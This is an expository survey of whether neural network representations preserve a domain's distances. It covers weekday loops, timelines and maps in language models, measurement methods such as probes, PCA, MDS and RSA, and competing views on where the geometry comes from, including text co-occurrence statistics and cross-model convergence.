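# Whether learned representations keep the distances of the domain they represent

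## What it means for a network to keep a domain's distances

Representational geometry is the study of which items a neural network's internal states place close together, which they place far apart, and what shape the items form as a whole. The shapes are often familiar. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) show in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* that the weekdays lie on a loop in calendar order in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) found in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* that the years of the twentieth century lie along a curve in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023) extracted enough latitudes and longitudes from language models to draw a rough map.

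The order of the days of the week around a loop doesn't determine the distances between them. Thursday is three days from Monday, and Tuesday is one. A network might place Thursday three times as far from Monday as Tuesday is, or only somewhat farther. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the loop for more than illustration.

### Activation vectors and domain metrics

A network processes its input in stages called layers, each of which transforms lists of numbers and passes the results to the next. A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one list per token at every layer. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation vector. A vector of two numbers would mark a point on a sheet of paper, but real ones are much longer. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which turns a whole text into a single vector, returns 3,072 numbers. The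 straight-line distance between two vectors is still calculated as it is on paper, by squaring the difference between each pair of corresponding numbers, adding the squares and taking the square root.

The activation vector for Wednesday changes with the surrounding text. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore asked Llama many questions like "what day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the vectors over all questions with the same answer to get one vector per day. Most work on the subject uses averages like these. Averaging can make a model's representations look more orderly than they are. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, point out that the averages may lie close to a curve while the individual vectors scatter widely around it.

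The other half of the comparison is the domain and its metric, the rule that gives the distance between any two of its items. The distance between two years is the difference between them. The distance between two weekdays is the number of days separating them by the shorter way round the week, so Sunday is one day from Monday, not six. Modell and colleagues define a feature as a set of values together with a distance on that set. The researcher has to supply the metric, and for some domains (Modell and colleagues mention emotions) nobody has a good candidate.

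### Second-order isomorphism

In 1970, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman addressed the same problem for minds instead of networks. They proposed that the relations among mental representations should match the relations among the objects represented, and called this match a second-order isomorphism. For example, the representation of a square need not be square, but it should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash. This avoids a difficulty with the older view that an internal state represents a thing by resembling it, since it is hard to say what in the brain would be square when someone looks at a square.

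A match of this kind does not depend on the position, orientation or overall size of the arrangement of representations. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists*, a 2025 tutorial, illustrates the point about size by noting that the street layouts of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo can be compared even though Madison is much smaller. Distances in activation space are not measured in units such as kilometres or days, so they can match the domain's distances only up to one common factor. A mapping that achieves this is called an isometry (strictly, a scaled isometry).

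### Five grades of claim

The claim that a network "encodes the distances" of a domain can mean any of five things, ranging roughly from weak to strong.

1. The coordinate is readable. Some weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector returns the item's value, such as the year. For a cycle, two weighted sums return the sine and cosine of its position.
2. The order is right. The representations of a concept's values lie on a curve or surface, the representation manifold. Anyone who travelled along it would meet the items in the order they have in the domain, and a cyclic domain would close into a loop.
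3. The ranking of distances is right. Pairs that are farther apart in the domain are farther apart in the network, by no fixed factor.
4. On-manifold distances are proportional. The shortest path between two vectors that stays on the manifold is a fixed multiple of the domain distance.
5. Straight-line distances are proportional too.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar ordering for comparisons between two models. Agreement on which items are neighbours is weaker than agreement on the order of all distances, which is weaker than agreement on the distances themselves up to scale. Two models can therefore pass a weaker test and fail a stronger one. The same reasoning applies when a model is compared with the domain's own table of distances instead of a second model.

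Real cases fall between the grades. Bassi and Tomar tested whether three small open models represent the order of magnitude of numbers in ordinary text, which is roughly their count of digits. Magnitude was partly readable, since a weighted sum of the activations at the best layer accounted for between 54 and 69 percent of its variance on held-out text. But the average vectors for successive magnitudes did not form an ordered curve.

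Modell and colleagues measured each year's position along a curve in GPT-2 small's representations and found a rank correlation with the calendar above 0.99. Distances along the curve were not proportional to the number of years between dates, because recent years lie farther apart than early ones. But when they measured the domain by differences in the logarithm of (2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, the distances along the curve fitted that metric with a correlation of 0.99. Both metrics put the years in the same order, so no test of order could have distinguished between them. A claim that distances are proportional therefore always depends on the chosen metric, and a researcher who tries enough metrics will find some that fit.

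The grades nest properly only if the ranking is of distances along the manifold, but most published rankings use straight-line distances or angles. In a space with no spare dimensions, the complete ranking of distances among many points nearly fixes their arrangement, up to size, rotation and reflection, but activation space has spare dimensions. Bending a straight timeline into a half-circle preserves the full ranking of straight-line distances, although it shortens the distances between far-apart points much more than those between close ones. Bending it further, into a horseshoe, brings the first year close to the last, which changes the ranking of straight-line distances but leaves distances along the curve unchanged.

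### The weekday circle

Put seven points at equal intervals on a circle of radius 1, one for each weekday. The distance along the circle between neighbours is one seventh of the circumference, about 0.90, and it doubles and triples for gaps of two and three days. For the straight line, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, give the formula 2 sin(πδ), where δ is the gap as a fraction of the whole cycle. With δ at 1/7, 2/7 and 3/7 the numbers are these:

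| Gap in days | Distance along the circle | Straight-line distance | Straight-line distance, one-day gap = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.56 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 2.69 | 1.95 | 2.25 |

Distances along the manifold have the ratio 1:2:3, the same as the distances between the days on the calendar. Straight-line distances preserve the ranking but not the ratio, because the chord between distant days cuts across the circle.

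No arrangement of the weekdays in ordinary space can make the straight-line distances between them proportional to their distances in the weekly cycle. If one did, the distance from Monday to Wednesday would equal the distance from Monday to Tuesday plus that from Tuesday to Wednesday, which happens only if the three points lie on one line with Tuesday in the middle. The same holds for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, and for Wednesday, Thursday and Friday, so Friday would lie on that line too, four steps from Monday. But Friday is only three days from Monday, counting backwards. The same argument applies to months, hours and any other evenly spaced cycle of more than three items, so a network that lacks straight-line proportion for such a cycle has not made an error.

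Across the 21 pairs of weekdays, the straight-line distances on this perfect circle have a correlation of 0.987 with the number of days apart, although they are not proportional to it. A representation can therefore have a correlation near 1 and still fail at the fifth grade.

A theorem by Modell and colleagues explains why the fourth grade is often the natural one to expect. They scale activation vectors to length one and compare them by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Suppose that for *nearby* items this similarity is a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared domain distance d². The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their cosine. Close to zero, g is about 1 + g′(0)d², so the straight-line distance is about √(−2g′(0)) times d. Every short step on the manifold is therefore the same multiple of the matching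 step in the domain, and so is the total length of any path made of such steps. The theorem needs no assumption about distant items and doesn't guarantee anything about the straight-line distance between them.

In OpenAI's embeddings of the 365 dates of the year, estimated distances along the manifold correlated with days apart at 0.97, while cosine similarity stopped tracking the number of days between dates that were far apart. The fit depended on first reducing the vectors to a few dimensions, and the discarded dimensions often held clear structure of their own.

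Llama's representations of weekdays show the same gap between path and straight-line distances, this time when compared with distances between the model's answers, meaning the probabilities it gives to each day. Wurgaft and colleagues found that distances along the loop of activations correlated at 0.99 with distances along the loop of answers, while straight-line distances between activations correlated at 0.89. Straight-line distances on a perfect circle would still give about 0.99, so the lower figure suggests that the activation loop has extra bends. For people's ages, which form an open curve, the two correlations were 0.999 and 0.36.

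### How researchers measure it

A linear probe is the simplest tool. The researcher collects activation vectors with known values (years, say), fits the weighted sum that best predicts the value, and checks it on held-out vectors. Success supports only the claim that the value is readable, not any stronger claim, because a probe can succeed using one direction in the space and does not measure how the vectors are spread over the others. This is how Bassi and Tomar could find magnitudes without finding a curve.

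Most of the published pictures of loops and curves come from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. A clean loop in a plot of the first two or three components is evidence for order, but the plot can misrepresent distances because it leaves out the remaining directions. Weekdays and months in Mistral 7B, another open language model, look like circles in the first two components, but Modell and colleagues added the third and found that the loops also rise and fall along it. The share of variation along the first component can mislead as well. Bassi and Tomar report a share of more than 90 percent for the depth of nested brackets, but in one of their models depths 2 to 10 had nearly identical directions and only depth 0 stood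 apart, so the representation was closer to marking whether there was any nesting than to measuring its depth.

To test whether distances along the manifold are proportional to distances in the domain, one must first estimate the manifold. Wurgaft and colleagues drew a smooth curve through the averages and measured distances along it. Modell and colleagues linked each vector to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest path through the links. This method can go badly wrong if a single false link joins two distant parts of the curve.

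Unlike PCA, multidimensional scaling (MDS) starts from a table of distances. It places points in a low-dimensional space so that the distances between them match the table as closely as possible, and the remaining mismatch is called stress. *The psychophysical dimensions of similarity among random shapes* used a version of MDS that needs only the ranking of the table's entries, and recovered six dimensions from people's similarity judgments of 20 random forms. A low-stress picture that matches the domain supports the fourth grade if the table contains on-manifold distances, and the fifth if it contains straight-line distances.

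Tiblias and colleagues adapt MDS to compare hypotheses about the shape of a representation. For each candidate shape (a line, a logarithmic line, a half-circle, a circle, separate clusters), they specify the distances it would have, find the linear projection of the activation vectors that best reproduces them, and compute the stress on held-out vectors. A good score for the circle means that the dates form an evenly spaced circle in some flat projection of activation space, so on-manifold proportion holds inside that projection. Different shapes often score similarly, and choosing between them then depends on repeated cross-validation and significance tests.

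Representational similarity analysis (RSA) came into language research from neuroscience and is the most direct descendant of Shepard and Chipman's idea. The researcher makes one table of the distances between every pair of activation vectors, makes a second table for the same items from the domain metric or from people's judgments, and correlates the two. *Representational geometry*, a review of the method in neuroscience, explains that RSA is appealing because it compares only the tables, so researchers don't have to work out which neuron in a brain corresponds to which unit in a model.

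Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, used RSA to compare two domains inside a small open model from Google. They made vectors for 18 water words, from "ice" to "steam", and for temperatures in degrees Celsius. They then took the differences between colder and warmer items and tested whether the differences among water words relate to one another as the matching differences among temperatures do. The rank correlation between the two sets of relations was 0.62, compared with an average of 0.31 when the labels were shuffled at random. The shuffled average is well above zero because two differences that share an endpoint resemble each other whatever the labels. The step from icy to boiling water and the step from 1 to 100 degrees point in almost unrelated directions, as do most such pairs, so the match is second-order. Cowley and colleagues chose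 to correlate ranks so that stretching the distances without changing their order would not affect the result. Rank-based RSA can therefore support the third grade but never the fourth or fifth.

None of these tools shows that the network does anything with the arrangement. To test that, researchers use causal interventions, in which they change an activation vector while the network is running and see whether the output changes as the geometry predicts. Wurgaft and colleagues moved Llama's vector from one weekday to another in 50 steps. The answer passed through the days in between when the steps followed the loop, but jumped when they followed a straight line. The conclusion depends on which output researchers measure. Bassi and Tomar swapped the part of a vector that lay in the three main directions of a manifold, and the accuracy of a *probe* collapsed. This locates the information, but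 they say it leaves open whether the model's own text would change. An intervention alone establishes none of the five grades. It adds evidence that the network's computation depends on whichever grade the other tools support.

### Five views of where the geometry comes from

One view is that capable networks recover the structure of the world, so networks with different training data and tasks converge on the same arrangement. A second is that the geometry comes from the statistics of text, in which the words for neighbouring days or years appear in similar contexts. A third is that the training objective determines which distances are preserved, so the distances in two networks may have the same order but different values. A fourth is that the geometry depends on what the network has to compute, since bending a curve through extra dimensions lets the next layer calculate more from it with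 weighted sums. A fifth, sceptical view is that much of the apparent geometry comes from the measuring tools and the researcher's choice of metric, and so is weak evidence about the network.

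## The view that networks recover the structure of the world

A map of 39,585 places has about 783 million pairwise distances, all of which can be calculated from two coordinates per place, or fewer than 80,000 numbers. A network that must predict a great deal of text about places, with limited room to store what it learns, would therefore benefit from storing positions, which would form a map, instead of facts about pairs. The same reasoning applies to dates, temperatures and anything else with a simple underlying order. On this view, networks come to resemble the world because the world's arrangement is the most compact summary of the data.

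The argument does not depend on the particular network, so Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, expect different networks to approach one shared representation. They give three reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one. Training also favours simple solutions, more strongly in larger networks, which discourages complicated representations specific to one network. Photographs and sentences are partial records of the same world, so the representations in vision and language models should become more similar as the models improve.

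### Maps and timelines in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, took the idea literally and tried to extract a map. They used Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Pythia, a family of smaller ones. They collected three sets of place names and three sets of dated names and headlines, ran each name through a model and kept the activation vector of its last token at every layer. Then they fitted linear probes to return the latitude and longitude, or the date, and scored them on names left out of the fitting. These are the results for the largest model:

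| Dataset | Names | R² on held-out names | Error, block included | Error, block left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
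| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

R² is the share of the variance in the true values that the probe accounts for. For each name, the error is the fraction of other names whose predicted positions lie closer to its true position than its own prediction does, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and larger models did better. Probes that could also fit curved relations scored only slightly higher (0.926 against 0.911 for the world), so the coordinates can be recovered with a simple weighted sum.

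A probe could reach a high R² even if the model had no map. Suppose the model stores only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A probe could multiply each country's direction by that country's latitude and sum the results, which would put every place at the centre of its country. The geometry would then come from the labels used to fit the probe. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out a whole country, state, borough, century, decade or year when fitting the probe. The error for an omitted country more than doubled but stayed well below 0.5. The probes tended to put the country in the right direction from the rest, but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real map, because a hierarchy of memberships that cut across national borders could give the same result. Results for omitted boroughs of New York were close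 to chance. Omitting a century made hardly any difference, so the evidence is stronger for a timeline than for a map.

The probes also worked on types of place they weren't trained on. When Gurnee and Tegmark left one type, such as natural landmarks, out of the training data, the average error on that type rose only from 0.113 to 0.147. The model apparently uses the same representation of latitude for cities and lakes.

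None of this establishes that the representations preserve distances. When Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes to only the main principal components of the activation vectors, rank correlation rose with the number of components much faster than R² did. With a few components, the probe put the names in roughly the right order, but it needed many more to get the values right. Gurnee and Tegmark infer that the model has its own coordinate system, which the probe converts into degrees. Even a perfect conversion would not give distances in kilometres, because a degree of longitude spans about 111 kilometres at the equator and half that at 60 degrees north. A flat plot of latitude against longitude therefore stretches Scandinavia from east to west.

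### When a metric would carry over

The theorem by Modell and colleagues described above gives a precise condition for a representation to preserve distances, based on two hypotheses. The weaker one, continuous correspondence, is that each value of a feature has its own direction in activation space and that this direction changes smoothly with the value. This gives the representation the right overall shape, so an interval of years becomes an unbroken curve and the cycle of dates becomes a closed loop, but the curve may still stretch in some places and shrink in others. The stronger hypothesis is that a single rule relates cosine similarity to the distance between nearby values everywhere along the curve, which rules out this uneven stretching.

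They tested the stronger hypothesis directly by plotting cosine similarity against squared domain distance for every pair of items. If the hypothesis is right, the points should lie near a single line or curve that slopes downwards as distance increases from zero. For years in GPT-2 small, using the logarithmic metric that suited them, the coefficient was 0.84, where 1 would mean that distance fully determines similarity.

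The logarithm's success poses a problem for the view that networks recover the structure of the world. Calendar years are all about the same length, but on the logarithmic metric that fits, the step from 1998 to 1999 is 5.8 times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. A defender can answer that a model needs finer distinctions among recent years because it has more recent events to keep apart, which is also a fact about the world, though it is equally a fact about what people write. The theorem holds regardless of why nearby years are similar, so it explains how a metric could carry over into a network but not where the metric comes from.

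### Arrangements that form within one prompt

The maps and timelines above could simply reflect arrangements already present in the training text. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, tested whether a model can form the geometry of an arrangement it has not seen before. They scattered 16 common words with no obvious connection, such as "apple" and "sand", over a four-by-four grid. They then gave Llama 3.1 8B a list of the words visited on a random walk between neighbours, without describing the grid. As the list grew, the average vectors for the words, plotted on their first two principal components, came to form the grid. The same happened with words arranged in a ring. In one such ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, and almost opposite each other at layer 26, matching their positions in the ring.

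To measure the change, Park and colleagues added up the squared straight-line distances between all pairs of words that are neighbours on the grid. This sum, the Dirichlet energy, fell as the list grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at naming a valid next word. The energy would also fall if all the words collapsed onto one point, but the words stayed distinct. Park and colleagues also proved that when vectors minimise this energy without collapsing, their first two principal components give the spectral embedding of the graph, a standard way of drawing a network on a plane.

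A representation can have low energy and still distort distances. In the spectral embedding of a four-by-four grid, the middle gap in each row is 1.41 times as wide as the outer gaps. The grids in Llama were also wider in the middle. Park and colleagues attribute this to the random walk, which visits central words more often, but energy minimisation alone would produce some of it. Because the energy depends only on distances between neighbours, *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) also measures the correlation between distances in the model and distances on the grid. It notes that for some models and layouts the structure forms early and then degrades.

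Learning a new arrangement from context doesn't erase the old one. When Park and colleagues linked the weekdays in a scrambled order, the ring in calendar order stayed in the first two principal components of the model's representations, and a ring in the scrambled order appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model still followed the scrambled order in its answers.

Researchers disagree about what the model has inferred. Llama's accuracy improved slowly and then quickly, which doesn't fit simple memorisation of which words have followed which. On a ring of 50 words, a model that only needed to have seen the current word once would be right about 87 percent of the time after 100 words, with no sudden change of pace. Park and colleagues suggest that the model searches for the structure of the whole graph. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) recounts a reply by Andy Arditi, who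 identified attention heads in the same model that look up what followed a word earlier in the prompt. Arditi argues that these heads accumulate local transitions, and that this explains the jump in accuracy without any inference about the whole grid. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) derives the observed shapes mathematically from a general tendency, across layers and as the context grows, towards patterns that change slowly from neighbour to neighbour.

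The experiment rules out the idea that a model can only have geometry it stored during training. It is weaker evidence that networks recover the structure of a world underlying the text. In a random walk, words that are neighbours on the grid are also neighbours in the text, so a network that tracked only which words occur together would have enough information to reproduce the grid.

### Water and degrees Celsius

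Cowley and colleagues came closer to separating the two. They made vectors for water words from texts that mention no numerical temperatures, and vectors for temperatures from texts that mention no water words. The match described above still appeared, and was as strong for Fahrenheit as for Celsius. Corresponding steps in the two sets pointed in almost unrelated directions, so the match doesn't come from a shared "hotter" direction. The individual concepts also had little in common. Cowley and colleagues compared them with a sparse autoencoder, which expresses each vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. "Boiling water" and "100 °C" shared none of their top 20 features. The match was also present in two models with 32 billion parameters.

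On this view, temperature orders both domains in the network because it orders both in the world. But Cowley and colleagues found similar matches for metaphors. The arrangement of words for war ("attack", "defend", "surrender") resembled that of words for argument ("criticise", "justify", "concede"), although the training texts used the war words only literally. Arguments resemble battles mainly in the way people think and talk about them, so a shared arrangement can come from language or culture as easily as from physics. The method also missed some obvious parallels. Doctors have patients as lawyers have clients, but only two of ten pairs of professions matched better than chance. Cowley and colleagues suspect that the professions are too similar for the method to isolate the roles.

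### Whether different networks converge

Comparing networks with each other avoids the choice of a domain metric. Huh and colleagues give a formal argument for convergence in an idealised world. The world is a sequence of events, and each kind of observation, such as an image or a sentence, is a one-to-one recoding of them. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. Its best solution, under mild conditions, satisfies

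f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant,

where f(a) is the vector for observation a and P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. The logarithm is called pointwise mutual information. A one-to-one recoding leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so a network that sees only images and a network that sees only text end up with the same table of products, up to a constant. The constant cancels when one calculates straight-line distances, so those would be identical too.

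The argument supports agreement between networks more strongly than agreement with the world. The distances the networks converge on measure how often events occur together. They would match distances in kilometres only if co-occurrence fell off with distance in just the right way. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) raises a related philosophical objection that the "model of reality" in the hypothesis is not a representation, so representations could not converge to it. The table of products avoids that objection, but it is only a table of statistics.

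Real captions are not one-to-one recodings either. Huh and colleagues concede that no sentence conveys all of a solar eclipse and no photograph conveys a belief in free speech. Their main test used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair, they found the ten nearest images according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, then measured the fraction of neighbours the two lists shared. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but the highest score was 0.16, or fewer than two in ten, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance.

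Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the apparent convergence comes from how similarity is measured. Some similarity scores are above zero even for unrelated sets of vectors, and they rise when the vectors have more dimensions. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, which favours deep models because they have more pairs. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times, repeated the whole procedure each time, including the choice of the best layers, and rescaled each score so that zero meant no better than shuffled data. The correction lowered the correlation between the language model's capability and centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the full tables of similarities, from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between capability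 and the overlap of nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA sensitive to distances between close items showed no alignment, so the networks increasingly agreed about which items are neighbours but not about how far apart they are.

Whether the global trend disappears may depend on how researchers preprocess the data. Shi and colleagues report that, with the preprocessing Huh and colleagues used, corrected CKA still rises with language model size at middle and final layers. They conclude that global convergence is an open question.

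Even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car, and it will be the same one in both models. With millions of pictures, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose in the vision model and a caption about the same make in the language model. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement between models of the same kind held as the collection grew. Agreement between image and text models was stable only when the number of neighbours compared grew too, at one percent of the collection. Text and image models thus share broad categories but differ in how they arrange the items within them.

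Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models had stopped becoming more aligned with vision. The quality of the captions seems to explain some of this. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, tested 21 language models on several sets of captions. With detailed human descriptions, alignment had a correlation of 0.66 with scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam. The correlation was 0.59 when they cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length, and 0.46 with the noisy Wikipedia captions. Alignment did not track scores on mathematics problems. The best pairs of a vision model and a text model scored above 0.3 for alignment, higher than CLIP, a model trained specifically to match images with captions, but far below the 0.5 typical of two models of the same kind. These tests used the ten nearest of 1,024 items, so they give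 evidence about the trend in coarse structure but do not resolve the disagreement about fine structure.

Language models resemble one another much more. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied 23 of them and found agreement both in how concepts are arranged and in how a change of context moves them. A model's similarity to the strongest model in how context moves concepts correlated at 0.78 with its MMLU score but only 0.31 with its size. That fits the idea that competence drives convergence, but Hu and colleagues can't rule out that the more capable models simply had better training data. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, fitted maps from the activations of one language model to those of another. Three quarters of the way through both models, a general linear map, which can stretch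 some directions and shrink others, explained 34 percent of the variance on held-out factual questions. A pure rotation, which keeps all distances, did worse than a linear map fitted to shuffled data. But the rotation couldn't change the overall scale, so the two models' distances could still agree up to a common factor. Linear maps fitted to factual questions failed completely on arithmetic.

### Predictions that separate this view from its rivals

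Finding a map or a circle in a model's representations doesn't favour this view, because *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives such shapes from word co-occurrence alone. Agreement among language models doesn't favour it either, because they all learn from similar text.

The evidence would be much better if networks trained on different kinds of data agreed on distances. If networks recover the structure of the world, a vision model and a language model should come to agree on fine distances as both improve, provided their data carry the same information. Networks with different objectives or tasks should keep disagreeing, however capable they become, if the training objective or the computation determines the distances. So far the agreement covers only broad categories and neighbours, which is not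 enough to establish this view.

This view can also be tested where the text gives a distorted picture of the world. Writers say more about recent years than about distant ones, and they seldom mention two obscure neighbouring streets together. If better networks recover the structure of the world, they should space years more evenly and place the obscure streets more accurately, but if their geometry copies the text, the distortions should remain as long as the text has them. The closest case in Gurnee and Tegmark's data is New York, where the R² rose from 0.219 in the smallest Llama-2 model to 0.359 in the largest. The rise is consistent with this view, but it could also occur because larger models remember more of what they have read about New York.

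## The view that geometry copies the statistics of text

One view is that the geometry of language models' representations comes from how often words appear near each other in text. An article about Lyon is more likely to mention Grenoble than Osaka, and a report of a January storm is more likely to mention February than August. A program that only counted such co-occurrences could therefore put cities and months in roughly the right arrangement. On this view, the geometry matches the world only where people's habits of writing do.

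### Maps from word counts

Researchers were inferring the locations of places from text long before large language models existed, and *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) lists several examples. In 2009 Louwerse and Zwaan recovered the relative positions of cities with latent semantic analysis, which compresses a table of how often words appear in different documents. Others later predicted the coordinates of cities and countries from word2vec, which gives each word one fixed vector based on the words around it. In 2021 Liétard and colleagues found that three early language models predicted city coordinates no better than word2vec did.

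Louwerse and Benesh recovered the layout of a fictional place, Middle-earth, from the text of *The Lord of the Rings*, as Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) note in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*. The 2026 paper uses an almost equally simple method, subtracting the embeddings of early texts from those of late ones and ranking other texts along the resulting direction. This put American presidential speeches in roughly chronological order, although a ranking can't show whether the distances are right.

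Barenholtz took the places and historical figures from Gurnee and Tegmark's study and replaced the model's activations with fixed word vectors. Averaging the vectors of the words in each name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, compared with 0.87 and 0.78 for Llama-2 7B. Much of the gap arose because a name like "Springfield" can refer to several places. Fixed vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, each about a single place or person, reached 0.79 and 0.80. On the same items, Llama-2 scored about 0.90 and 0.82, so it had no clear advantage for years of death. It was much more precise about places, with half its predictions falling within 758 kilometres of the true location, compared with 2,448 kilometres for the article vectors.

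The probes could pick up longitude from words that don't state coordinates. The names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising", and those of western places were closer to the names of American universities. Such clues sort places into countries and regions, which is most of what a high R² requires, since a predictor that put every place at its country's average position would score about 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.06 for one set of word vectors and 0.35 for Llama-2. The comparison doesn't show whether Llama-2's advantage there comes from richer word associations or from something closer to a map.

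### How co-occurrence becomes a circle

Word counts contain a lot of geography, but that doesn't explain why months form a circle or years a curve. Karkada and colleagues derive these shapes from a table with one entry for every pair of words. If words i and j make up shares P_i and P_j of a text, and a pair of nearby words is i and j with probability P_ij, the entry is

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)].

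The entry is zero if the words occur together as often as chance predicts, positive if more often, and negative if less often. It is close to the pointwise mutual information in Huh and colleagues' argument, but it always lies between −2 and 2.

Word2vec and similar methods learn the leading eigenvectors of this table. Each eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, and multiplying it by the table only scales it by a factor called its eigenvalue. A word's coordinate along the first principal component is its number in the first eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue's absolute value. The second eigenvector gives the second coordinate in the same way, and so on.

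Suppose the entry for two months depends only on the gap between them, so that January and February have the same entry as June and July. The function C(gap), which gives the entry for each gap, is the co-occurrence kernel. Moving every month along by one place leaves the table unchanged. The eigenvectors of such a table are waves, because moving a wave along the cycle produces only a mixture of the sine and cosine at the same frequency.

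Each month therefore has the coordinates

a₁ cos(πx), a₁ sin(πx), a₂ cos(2πx), a₂ sin(2πx), …

up to a common factor, where x runs from −1 to 1 over the year. The first pair traces a circle once a year, the second goes round twice, and the third three times. Years of history don't wrap around, so their waves have frequencies that are not whole numbers. Their first two components form an open arch, and the later ones add ripples. PCA produces similar waves from almost any smoothly declining similarity, so the waves alone don't prove that the similarity came from text.

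In Wikipedia, the entries for months and for years both fit an exponential kernel, exp(−gap/σ), where σ sets how slowly co-occurrence falls. For a cycle, the kernel also adds up the gaps that go round the year more than once. With many evenly spaced items, the squared amplitudes are

aₙ² = 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²).

The year is two units long, so σ = 1 means half a year. With that value, the first three squared amplitudes are about 0.18, 0.05 and 0.02. The squared amplitudes of all the frequencies add up to 0.31, so the circle accounts for 59 percent of the variation, and a plot of the first two components shows little besides the circle. The third component belongs to the second frequency, which rises and falls twice a year. This bends the loop into the shape of a Pringle crisp and explains why Modell and colleagues saw the loops in Mistral rise and fall. If co-occurrence fell off ten times as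 fast (σ = 0.1), the first three squared amplitudes would be 0.18, 0.14 and 0.11, and the circle would account for only about 20 percent of the variation.

### What the kernel does to distances

With enough dimensions, and if no eigenvalue is negative, the inner product of two word vectors equals their entry in the table. The straight-line distance follows directly. For any two vectors,

|w_i − w_j|² = w_i · w_i + w_j · w_j − 2 w_i · w_j.

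The first two products are both C(0) and the third is C(gap), so the squared distance is 2(C(0) − C(gap)).

If the kernel falls steadily, longer gaps always give longer distances, but the distances are not proportional to the gaps. On an open timeline with C = exp(−gap/σ), the distance is √(2(1 − exp(−gap/σ))), which stays below √2, or about 1.41. It is 1.12 at a gap of σ, 1.32 at 2σ and 1.40 at 4σ. Increasing the gap beyond 4σ adds less than one percent to the distance, so a little noise could scramble the ranking of the longest distances.

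Distance along the path from item to item, by contrast, is proportional to the gap for any kernel, provided the items are evenly spaced. By symmetry, neighboring items are then all the same distance apart, so a path of six steps is six times as long as a path of one. The table below gives the distances for months with σ = 1, scaled so that a one-month gap is 1.

| Gap in months | Path through the months | Straight line, plain circle only | Straight line, all frequencies |
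|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.93 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.73 | 1.54 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.86 | 1.76 |

In the full space, July is only 1.76 times as far from January as February is. Each of the higher frequencies is small, but together they add almost as much distance between neighbouring months as between distant ones. A plot of the first two components leaves them out, so the distances look closer to the calendar's than they are.

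The exponential kernel also falls outside the theorem by Modell and colleagues, which requires similarity to be a smooth function of squared distance, because the kernel has a sharp peak at zero. For short gaps, the straight-line distance grows with the square root of the gap, so a single step of two years is about 1.41 times as long as a step of one year. Length along the path is therefore not proportional to elapsed time if the items are unevenly spaced. Keeping only a limited number of components smooths the curve and removes the problem at small scales.

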